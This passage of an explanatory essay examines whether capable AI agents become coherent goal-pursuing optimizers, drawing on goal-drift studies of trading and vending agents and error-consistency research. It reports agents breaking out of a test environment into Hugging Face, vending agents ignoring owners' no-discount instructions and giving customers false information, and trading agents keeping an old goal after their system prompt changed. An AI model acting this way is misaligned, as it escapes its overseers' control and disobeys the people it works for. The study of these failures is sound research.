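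Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem about an agent that can state, for any two situations, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. If the agent can't be exploited by a money pump, and it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it must demand payment to go from Z back to X. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it excludes only circular preferences, which is much less than Yudkowsky and Omohundro wanted. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Shah and Thornley eventually agreed on nearly all the mathematics. Money pumps give an agent a reason to avoid circular preferences, but they don't give every agent a reason to become an expected-utility maximizer.

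### What it costs to be exploitable

The philosopher Adam Bales, also writing in 2023, found a similar gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of disaster, however small, in return for a benefit. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10 percent, 0.1 percent or even one in a billion. This may be unwise, but nobody can exploit it to guarantee the agent a loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. Money pumps therefore don't support continuity, one of the four conditions, even if they support the others.

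Bales also questioned whether a capable system would bother to make itself immune to exploitation. Company boards usually decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences like the taxi passenger's. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Such boards survive in competitive markets, presumably because rivals seldom find a way to exploit the circularity and because voting has other advantages.

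People who exploit others rarely use money pumps. They lie, threaten or know more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of that. An AI company with a limited budget might do better to train its agent to spot fraud than to remove every cycle from the agent's preferences. A self-improving AI could even find consistency unattractive, contrary to what Omohundro expected. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might build a successor with a consistent ranking that puts A above C. The successor would then pay to replace C with A, even though the original AI prefers C.

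Bales concluded that exploitation will probably push advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximization, most strongly in situations it meets often and where others could exploit it. This claim is more modest than the original argument, and experimenters can test it. For example, a vending agent that haggles with wholesalers every day should have few exploitable cycles in its preferences about prices, but it may have many in its preferences about the colour of the machine.

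### What remains if the agent already has goals

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thinks Shah refuted something Yudkowsky never meant. Kosoy reads the coherence arguments as a conditional claim that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. Kosoy agrees that the theorems give no reason to think an agent is goal-directed, and that even the conditional claim has little content until someone restricts the utility function.

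On this reading, evidence about drifting agents does not count against the theorems. A defender could say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not goal-directed when it closed its shop and reported a $2 fee to the FBI, so the theorems did not apply to it. The defender then needs a test for goal-directedness other than whether the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer.

Ronny Fernandez, in a reply to Shah, suggested that a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected-utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict what it will do. To predict the twitching robot, a programmer could write one line that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and picked the one with the highest utility would be far longer and no more accurate. The same is true of the agent with the closed supplier, which sends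 the same email every morning for the entire month. It is much harder to write a script for an agent that finds a new wholesaler, raises its prices in a heatwave and moves the machine when the offices close. An observer who assumes that this agent wants to make money can predict all of these actions and may be able to predict what it does next.

Fernandez's proposal makes goal-directedness a matter of evidence, and it explains why Shah's utility function feels like a cheat. Nobody can write that function down until they know what the agent did, so it predicts nothing. Shah objected that many people, lacking a better model, treat their laptops as though they had goals, yet have no reason to fear that laptops will take over. This is a good objection to measuring goal-directedness by what one uninformed observer finds convenient, but a weaker one to comparing the lengths of two programs that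 predict equally well, which Fernandez also proposed. That comparison may be hard, though, and anyone who can predict an agent's behaviour well enough to make it hardly needs to ask whether the agent has a goal.

### Pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour.

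One thought experiment compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. An AI assistant could be in a similar position. It buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that can't be used in the mornings. The assistant may value that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change.

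Like Yudkowsky, Grace thinks the agent or its makers could act on such a reason, and she adds that more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one, with fewer conflicts. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of trades, or about riding dolphins. Since an agent that stops working against itself usually gets more done, she thinks coherence will tend to make agents more goal-directed.

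She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although computers may change much faster. AI Impacts goes further, saying the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases.

In the discussion of Grace's essay, her disagreement with Shah narrowed to one step. Grace distinguished an agent that weakly has goals, which has some sort of drive toward something at least sometimes, from one that strongly has goals, which pursues outcomes consistently. She argued that coherence pushes agents from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah agreed that this made sense, though he did not know how large the effect was. He had doubts about the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly.

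Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximizer on the inside. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points run out. People also die if they take too much damage, and a doctor might find a points system useful for deciding whom to treat first. But someone designing an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Ngo's objection applies to Grace's assistant. She can stipulate that it wants its owner to have more money, but an experimenter has to infer this, mostly from its behaviour.

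### Training on outcomes

Yudkowsky replied to Shah that training supplies the missing step. Grading an agent on outcomes penalizes going in circles. It would also penalize an overwhelming preference for one exact history, unless that history was successful. He cited OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. He argued that agents that cared only about arbitrary sequences of their own actions would have been too incoherent to break out of their test environment.

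This argument is much better than the one Shah attacked, but it depends on what developers reward and is not a theorem about rational agents. Another participant in the discussion split it into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that an agent that cares about outcomes and is good at achieving them will be coherent. The theorems help only with the second. To show why the first matters, the participant imagined a class of badly behaved teenagers running a pretend stock market, who care only about making the prices spell out their favourite numbers and not about ending up with more pretend money. Their market would be full of obvious profit opportunities that nobody took.

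Someone replied that the pranksters would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who wanted money. That is true if some of the class do want money, and it illustrates well what selection can do. But selection favours coherence only with respect to whatever it rewards. If a developer scores a vending agent on its final balance, but gives it zero for any run in which it lies to a supplier, the best-scoring agent will turn down profitable lies. It will look slightly incoherent if judged by its bank balance, but it will be consistent under the developer's scoring rule and safer to deal with than an agent that cares only about the balance.

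Training on outcomes therefore makes it more likely that an agent cares about outcomes, without guaranteeing that it cares about nothing else.

### Which versions of the premise agent behaviour can test

The coherent-optimizer premise covers several claims, and an agent's behaviour bears on them very differently.

| Claim about sufficiently capable agents | What would count against it |
|---|---|
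| Their behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories | Nothing |
| Their choices among a fixed set of outcomes meet all four conditions | A cycle, an Allais reversal, or a preferential gap |
| They avoid inconsistencies that cost them something they want | An agent that keeps paying after it has seen the loss and could stop |
| They keep an assigned goal and pursue it competently | An agent that understands its situation and has the means to continue, but drops the goal |
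| Training on outcomes makes them more consistent | Costly inconsistencies that survive a great deal of such training |

Long tasks such as Vending-Bench mainly test the modest version of the premise, which is about keeping an assigned goal. They can test this because the instructions state the goal, so nobody has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The theorems are of little use here, because an agent could rank outcomes consistently and still put its shop's profit near the bottom.

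The demanding version needs direct tests of preference, in which the experimenter fixes the outcomes and offers the agent many pairs of them.

A single experiment could separate the pressure that Grace and Yudkowsky describe from the stronger claim that capable agents become consistent everywhere. A developer would train a vending agent on profit and stop at intervals to offer it two sets of trades. In the first set, a circular preference among three wholesalers would cost the agent $20 each time it completed the circle. In the second, a circular preference among three colours for the machine would cost nothing. If only outcomes matter, the wholesaler circle should disappear, while the colour circle may remain. If both disappear, training on profit has produced more consistency than profit required, which would be evidence for the stronger claim.

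## Whether agents lose the goal or fail to carry it out

An agent can fail at a task with a stated goal while still pursuing that goal. Suppose a vending agent means to order 50 cans, orders 500 and runs out of money. It was trying to make a profit, so the bankruptcy mostly shows a lack of skill and is weak evidence against the coherent-optimizer premise. An agent that stops trying to make money on day 20 may end with the same bank balance, but its failure is much stronger evidence against the premise, even the modest version.

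Repeating the instructions is a simple way to test whether an agent has lost its goal or is failing to carry it out. An agent that goes back to work after a reminder had probably lost the goal or given something else priority. If an agent can already state its goal correctly but keeps making mistakes, a reminder adds little. The test is imperfect because a reminder may also lead an agent to check its work.

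### How small errors add up

An agent can fail most of its long tasks without its goal ever changing. The calculation for the job with 40 obstacles also applies to an agent's own mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If a single mistake fails a run, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step will have failed half its runs by about step 69, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy by about step 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to estimate how long a task a model can complete. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore last about ten times as long without any change in its goal.

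Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so they may last longer than the formula predicts. They may also fail sooner if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### An agent's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tests of AI agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering. In his constant-hazard model, a task's length is the time a human expert would need, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of it. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay, and its half-life is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-hour task.

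According to the model, the tasks an agent finishes 80 percent of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it finishes half the time, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close given how noisy the data were. For 99 percent reliability the ratio is about 1/70, so Sonnet would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

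Ord took the good fit as suggesting that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which should give them a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20 percent. People may be better than agents at correcting mistakes, though Ord pointed out that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

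In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents too. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with the curve

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and s sets the scale. A k of 1 gives the constant-hazard model. A smaller k seems to mean that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. The best fit for every AI model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. The difference matters most far from the time horizon. If an agent has a time horizon of one hour, a k of 0.6 gives it a 20 percent chance on a four-hour task, where a constant hazard gives it only 6 percent. On a 15-minute task it has a 74 percent chance instead of 84 percent.

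But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and its risk of failure is constant within each task. It has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one.

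| Success rate | 1-hour tasks | 2-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average | 50% | 41% | 33% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly with task length than it would if every task carried the same constant risk of failure. This is because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

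Zhao shows that running each task more than once can help. In this example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 41 percent of the time ((0.9² + 0.1²) / 2), the same as the success rate of a single run on tasks twice as long. A constant risk always produces this match. The matching tasks would be more than twice as long if the risk fell during a task, and less than twice as long if it rose.

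Zhao found no clear sign of falling risk for any model in METR's data. In the earlier of two data releases, the results for all five leading models counted against constant or falling risk. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The conclusion also holds only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder from the start, agents may seem to deteriorate during a task when they don't.

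Researchers have to look at what an agent does to learn what went wrong in a failed run, because Ord's curves and Zhao's comparison of repeated runs can't show it. An agent with a 1 percent chance per step of misreading an invoice produces the same curve as one with a 1 percent chance per step of abandoning the shop.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which a model could hardly lose its goal. They gave it a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Each turn supplied the next step, so the model did not have to plan. In the main experiment, it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

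All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best one, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models' accuracy declined as the run went on, although a constant accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn would have given the same result by turn 15.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They suggest that models learn in training to continue whatever text they are given, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

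Larger models kept going for longer but were no less prone to this effect. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show it, and they could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not manage even four steps, whereas its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

These were execution failures. Restating the goal could not have fixed them, because every turn already included the instructions. A correct record or time to reason did help. The Vending-Bench agents that kept rereading their own failed attempts to restock may have failed in a similar way, although adding numbers is a much simpler task than running a shop.

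### Runs that fall apart

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) looked for runs in which an agent's behaviour becomes disorganized. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52 percent on tasks that take at least two hours.

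They argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to stick with it. For example, one Qwen3 model succeeded on 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 minutes to two hours had four times as many steps, independent errors would reduce its success rate to 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, but it succeeded on only 22 percent. However, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9 percent to 84.8 percent, compared with a prediction of about 74 percent. The factor of four is also a guess. The data therefore give little reason to think that errors generally reinforce each other in this way.

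The test for a meltdown uses the agent's last five tool calls. If p is the share of those calls that went to a particular tool, the entropy of the pattern is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is zero when all five calls use the same tool and rises as the agent uses a wider mix. Khanal and colleagues record a meltdown when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19 percent of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13 percent of MiniMax M2.5's, but in at most 4 percent of any other model's. Those two models also completed the most work on these tasks. The explanation Khanal and colleagues offer is that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of hand.

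A simpler explanation is that the measure may partly detect versatile agents. Five calls that use four different tools have an entropy of 1.92 bits, enough to pass the threshold. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again would qualify, although this is a sensible way to fix a bug. An agent that calls one tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero and would never qualify, so the measure misses the loops that people usually mean by meltdowns.

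It also does not show whether an agent has lost its goal, since a confused agent may use its tools erratically while still trying to finish the task. Khanal and colleagues tested a scaffold in which the agent could save notes that then appeared in every prompt, but they did not test reminders of the goal. On tasks of half an hour or more, the notes did not improve any model's results and made six models' results worse.

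### Pressure on a trading agent

In other experiments, researchers give an agent one goal and then encourage it to pursue another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. They instructed the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter it received a budget and a choice of stocks, some of which suited one goal and some the other. News stories and emails from the firm's staff and investors contained arguments for the goal it had not been given, but no direct instruction to switch.

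The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into the right stocks under pressure than without it. If the agent invests 80 percent correctly without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and the highest possible score is 1.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to minimize emissions. The models drifted from both goals, so they were not just reverting to one they preferred. A stronger prompt, which called the goal their "one and only goal" and instructed them to ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

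This looks more like a change of goal than clumsy execution, because the agents bought the stocks that the emails favoured. But some of the drift score may come from agents that left money uninvested, which also counted as drifting. A human manager who kept getting such emails from the firm's own investors might also reasonably wonder whether the firm still wanted what it had originally asked for. Clearer wording at the start prevented much of the drift, which is consistent with the agents being unsure what the firm wanted, but the experiment does not show whether a reminder would have corrected an agent that had already drifted.

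Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue a different goal temporarily before returning to their main one. The longer agents spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the main one afterwards. Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text, much as the models in the adding task repeated their errors.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

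By early 2026, newer models largely resisted this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen3 model. When the goal was profit, all the newer models kept to it for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

Then they gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted toward low-emission stocks, and had them continue it for ten more quarters. The instruction to maximize profit was still at the top. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when they could reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit.

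These results include both losing the goal and failing to carry it out. Some of Qwen3's messages praised the firm's commitment to sustainability as if that had been its task all along, so it had apparently taken its goal from the record instead of the instructions. In a related experiment, the goal switched from low emissions to profit partway through. Qwen3 correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and put its new money into the most profitable stocks, but it kept the old low-emission stocks because nobody had explicitly told it to sell them. Keeping them was an execution failure, or perhaps a misunderstanding of what the instructions allowed.

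The score treats both as drift, because it depends on everything the agent owns:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total.

Suppose a model inherits $80 million of the wrong stocks, spends $10 million of new money on the right ones and sells nothing. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 80)/90, or about 0.89, even though every purchase served its goal.

To test whether clearer instructions would help, Menon and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to use its whole budget, including money tied up in earlier investments. GPT-5-mini, which had struggled without the sentence, then followed the goal consistently. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. The sentence explained how to pursue the goal without changing it, so GPT-5-mini's drift, at least, seems to have come from unclear instructions.

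The results also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which a model runs an emergency-room queue and is told to put insured patients first, while messages urge it to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all except Qwen3 recovered well. Sorting a queue takes fewer decisions than rebuilding a portfolio, which may explain the different results. If so, many of the trading models had not adopted a new goal but found the old one hard to carry out. The two simulations also differ in length and in the values involved, so difficulty is only one possible explanation.

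In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed its system prompt to tell it to minimize emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning enabled, Sonnet usually noticed the change, and in one case it expressed alarm at having done the opposite of its job. The standard models also tended to follow whatever the record suggested when it contradicted their original goal. Continuing a familiar pattern explains both results more simply than protecting the original goal does, although the trades in this test alone might look like goal protection.

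### Instructions that fall out of the record

In the trading experiments, the agent's instructions stayed in its prompt, but in other long runs they may disappear when the scaffold drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that dropping or summarizing messages lets a model with a short context window do a long job, at some risk to correctness.

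Suppose a scaffold shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens, and each step adds 500. On the first step, the owner writes that the agent must never sell below cost. About 60 steps later, that message is no longer in the prompt, and the agent may accept an offer below cost without having decided to disobey. The scaffold can prevent this by repeating the main objective at the top of every prompt. An instruction that the owner adds halfway through the run will still drop out unless someone copies it there too.

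Summaries lose instructions less predictably. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 summaries. A rule that rarely applies, such as a ban on one supplier, is easy to leave out because nothing in the recent record refers to it.

When an agent fails after losing the text that stated its goal, the failure is weak evidence about whether it would have kept the goal with that text available. Restating the instruction should fix the problem immediately. If the agent still disobeys, the missing text was not the whole cause.

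Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes between losing a commitment and losing track of what the commitment refers to. For example, an agent that has promised a customer a refund might forget the promise, or it might remember it but refund the wrong customer. Arjmandi built a puzzle-game agent that used ordinary code outside the language model to store the current plan and track which object each action affected. Removing the stored plan raised the share of steps on which the agent abandoned the plan from 0 to 100 percent, but its rate of acting on the wrong object stayed at zero.

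The striking figure comes from two usable runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level in any of 52 runs. The comparison also made abandonment very likely, because after removing the stored plan, the software worked out in the background what the full system would have planned but did not show this to the model. The model was therefore departing from a plan it could not see. Likewise, the code prevented errors about objects whether or not the model would have made them. The experiment therefore shows that the scaffold maintained the commitment to the plan, but not that the model had a goal of its own and gave it up.

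### Reversed decisions in real shops

Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's office. The agent stopped offering discounts and later resumed them. This reversal alone doesn't show whether its goal changed. The agent may have shifted from making money to pleasing customers, or it may have pursued profit throughout but repeatedly changed its assessment of whether discounts would help. It could also have lost the record of its earlier decision.

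Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes similar behaviour in more detail. By August 2025 the company had placed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with agents making the business decisions. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. They often gave discounts after being explicitly told not to.

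One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" during which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and it gave another customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000. A customer had asked it to rate people's trustworthiness and business value in every message, and it seemed to prioritize these ratings over profit. When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

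The agent had described the store-credit deal as an "incredible business investment", so it may still have been aiming at profit, but with terrible judgement. But the arithmetic was easy, and the agent did it once someone raised the subject. This suggests profit had stopped guiding its decisions, even if it could still talk about profit. Andon Labs blames the training that turns models into helpful chatbots, which try very hard to satisfy whoever is talking to them.

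Restating the goal seems to have helped more here than in the other cases. Andon Labs found that the agents got back on track when its staff or friendly customers reminded them to make a profit and to consider whether their plans were feasible. The company did not compare reminded agents with similar ones that got no reminder, and the advice about feasibility may explain some of the improvement. The agents also faced unusually hard conditions, because people tried to trick them several times a day. They sometimes gave customers false information about orders, but this happened because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window.

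In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the job of noticing when an agent needs a reminder, which otherwise falls to a person. They had one model watch a second model search for information to answer questions, and step in when the second model went off course. In one example, the searching agent had already found the actress it needed but ran three more searches about the same film. Shen and colleagues call this goal drift, but the agent was presumably still trying to answer the question and had failed to notice that it could move on.

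Without special training, the supervising model raised scores on seven sets of questions by only 1.84 points on average, and it made results worse when it supervised a team of five agents. After training on which interventions improved the final answer, it raised scores by 6.66 points for a single agent, while stepping in less than once per task, and by 5.34 points for the team. These results show that correcting an agent takes skill and that a badly judged intervention can be worse than none. The gains from training do not show that the searching agents had forgotten their goal, because the supervisor learned both when to step in and what to write.

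## Whether repeated runs fail in the same way

A single transcript often doesn't show whether an agent lost its goal or only carried it out badly. Running the same task many times gives a different kind of evidence, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while a muddled agent should fail in different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., released in January 2026 and later revised) is based on this contrast.

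The paper measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. Its first version called this "incoherence", and much of the dispute about the paper concerns that word.

### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a shop has 100 cans in stock, and an agent counts them in four separate runs. If it gets 110 every time, its error is all bias, the statistical term for a consistent mistake. If it gets 90, 95, 105 and 110, its average is exactly right, and its error is all variance, the scatter of the answers around their own average. Counts of 104, 108, 112 and 116 contain both. Their average is 110, so the squared bias is 10² = 100. They lie 6, 2, 2 and 6 away from that average, so the variance is (36 + 4 + 4 + 36)/4 = 20. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

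error = bias² + variance = 120.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. Here it is 20/120, or about 17 percent. It is 0 percent when the agent makes the same mistake every time and 100 percent when its mistakes average out to the right answer.

Agents that write software usually face tests that they either pass or fail. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose an agent passes a certain test with probability q. Then

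error = 1 − q, bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q),

and dividing the variance by the error leaves just q. An agent that improves from 50 to 90 percent cuts its error from 0.5 to 0.1, its squared bias from 0.25 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.25 to 0.09. It has become far more dependable, yet its error-incoherence has risen from 50 to 90 percent, because hardly any consistent error is left.

On such tests, the number is simply the chance that an agent that has just failed would pass on a second try. A similar reading works when researchers pool many tests by adding up the variances and the errors. The pooled figure is the chance that a failure picked at random from all the failures would be followed by a success if the agent tried the same test again. Improvement can therefore raise or lower the figure, as ten imaginary tests show.

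| | Pass rate on five easier tests | Pass rate on five harder tests | Average pass rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50% | 0% | 25% | 17% |
| Better at the easier tests | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Better at the harder tests | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Better at both | 90% | 50% | 70% | 57% |

The agents in the second and third rows both fail half the tests. Retrying the failed tests would not help the agent in the second row, but the agent in the third row would pass half of them on a second attempt.

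An agent that repeatedly fails a multiple-choice question may pick the same wrong answer each time or different ones. On the squared-error version of the measure, an agent that never gets a four-option question right but picks the three wrong answers equally often has an error-incoherence of one third. An agent that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. Both agents get the same score on a pass-or-fail test, because it counts every failure equally.

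### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and questions on many academic subjects (MMLU). The models also had to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench) and answer questions about AI safety, such as whether they would object to being disconnected.

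Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. A check with 100 attempts suggested that 30 were enough to estimate the average over a whole set of questions, but not the result for any single question. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and took three attempts with each set, so some of the measured variance comes from the changing examples rather than from randomness in the model's output.

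For the main results on GPQA, the leading models gave a probability for each possible answer. An unsure model could then divide the probability among several answers instead of guessing differently each time. The analysis mostly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, instead of squared distance. If a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 80 percent in one run and 20 percent in the next, variance makes up 24 percent of its error by this measure and 26 percent by squared distance. The two measures also produced similar trends in the experiments.

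On SWE-bench, the researchers scored every software test separately. A run ended after 250 messages or an hour, and if the agent reached either limit, they scored the software as if the agent had not changed it. All runs of a task that reached a limit therefore count as the same failure, even if one agent was nearly finished and another had been repeating the same steps.

### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

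The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with length. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering, and software tasks by how many actions the agents took. Bias also rose with length, but variance rose faster.

A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought this result trivially obvious, arguing that models make more ordinary mistakes on harder tasks, while a model with a bad goal has no reason to pursue it more often on them, so ordinary mistakes must make up a larger share of the error. But bias includes every repeated mistake, not only those that come from bad goals, and models could easily have made the same mistakes each time on hard questions. The arithmetic does not guarantee the result either. Making a single pass-or-fail test harder lowers q, which lowers error-incoherence. On the multiple-choice questions,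 accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, but error-incoherence rose. That could happen if a model's few errors on questions with short reasoning are mainly on ones it always misses, while on questions with long reasoning it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Difficulty is still an obvious alternative explanation, which the researchers tried to rule out by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

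The halves can be equally accurate and still differ in this way. For example, a model's short attempts might always get one question right and another wrong, so that retrying a failure never helps. Its long attempts might get the first question right 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. Half of its answers are right in both cases, but its error-incoherence rises from 0 in the short attempts to 37.5 percent in the long ones.

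A later critic on LessWrong accepted the correlation but explained it differently. For many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to more. The questions themselves would then make short attempts agree with each other more than long ones, whichever model answered. In the critic's view, the experiments support no conclusion about the models.

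That is too strong if the aim is to predict which runs to distrust, because the correlation helps whatever its cause. But the critic is right that the split does not show that longer thinking makes a model less consistent. Causation could also run the other way, since a confused agent will often take more steps.

In one experiment the researchers raised the amount of reasoning that each model's settings allowed. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself make errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger allowance may help models backtrack and correct themselves. They looked for signs of this by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. Its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, models of different sizes had higher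 error-incoherence on questions where the word appeared more often.

Averaging several attempts had a much larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging four attempts reduces it to 43 percent, and averaging 16 reduces it to 16 percent. The model is the same in each case, so error-incoherence depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. A scaffold could use the same method within a single run, for example by collecting several answers before placing a large order.

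### Larger models

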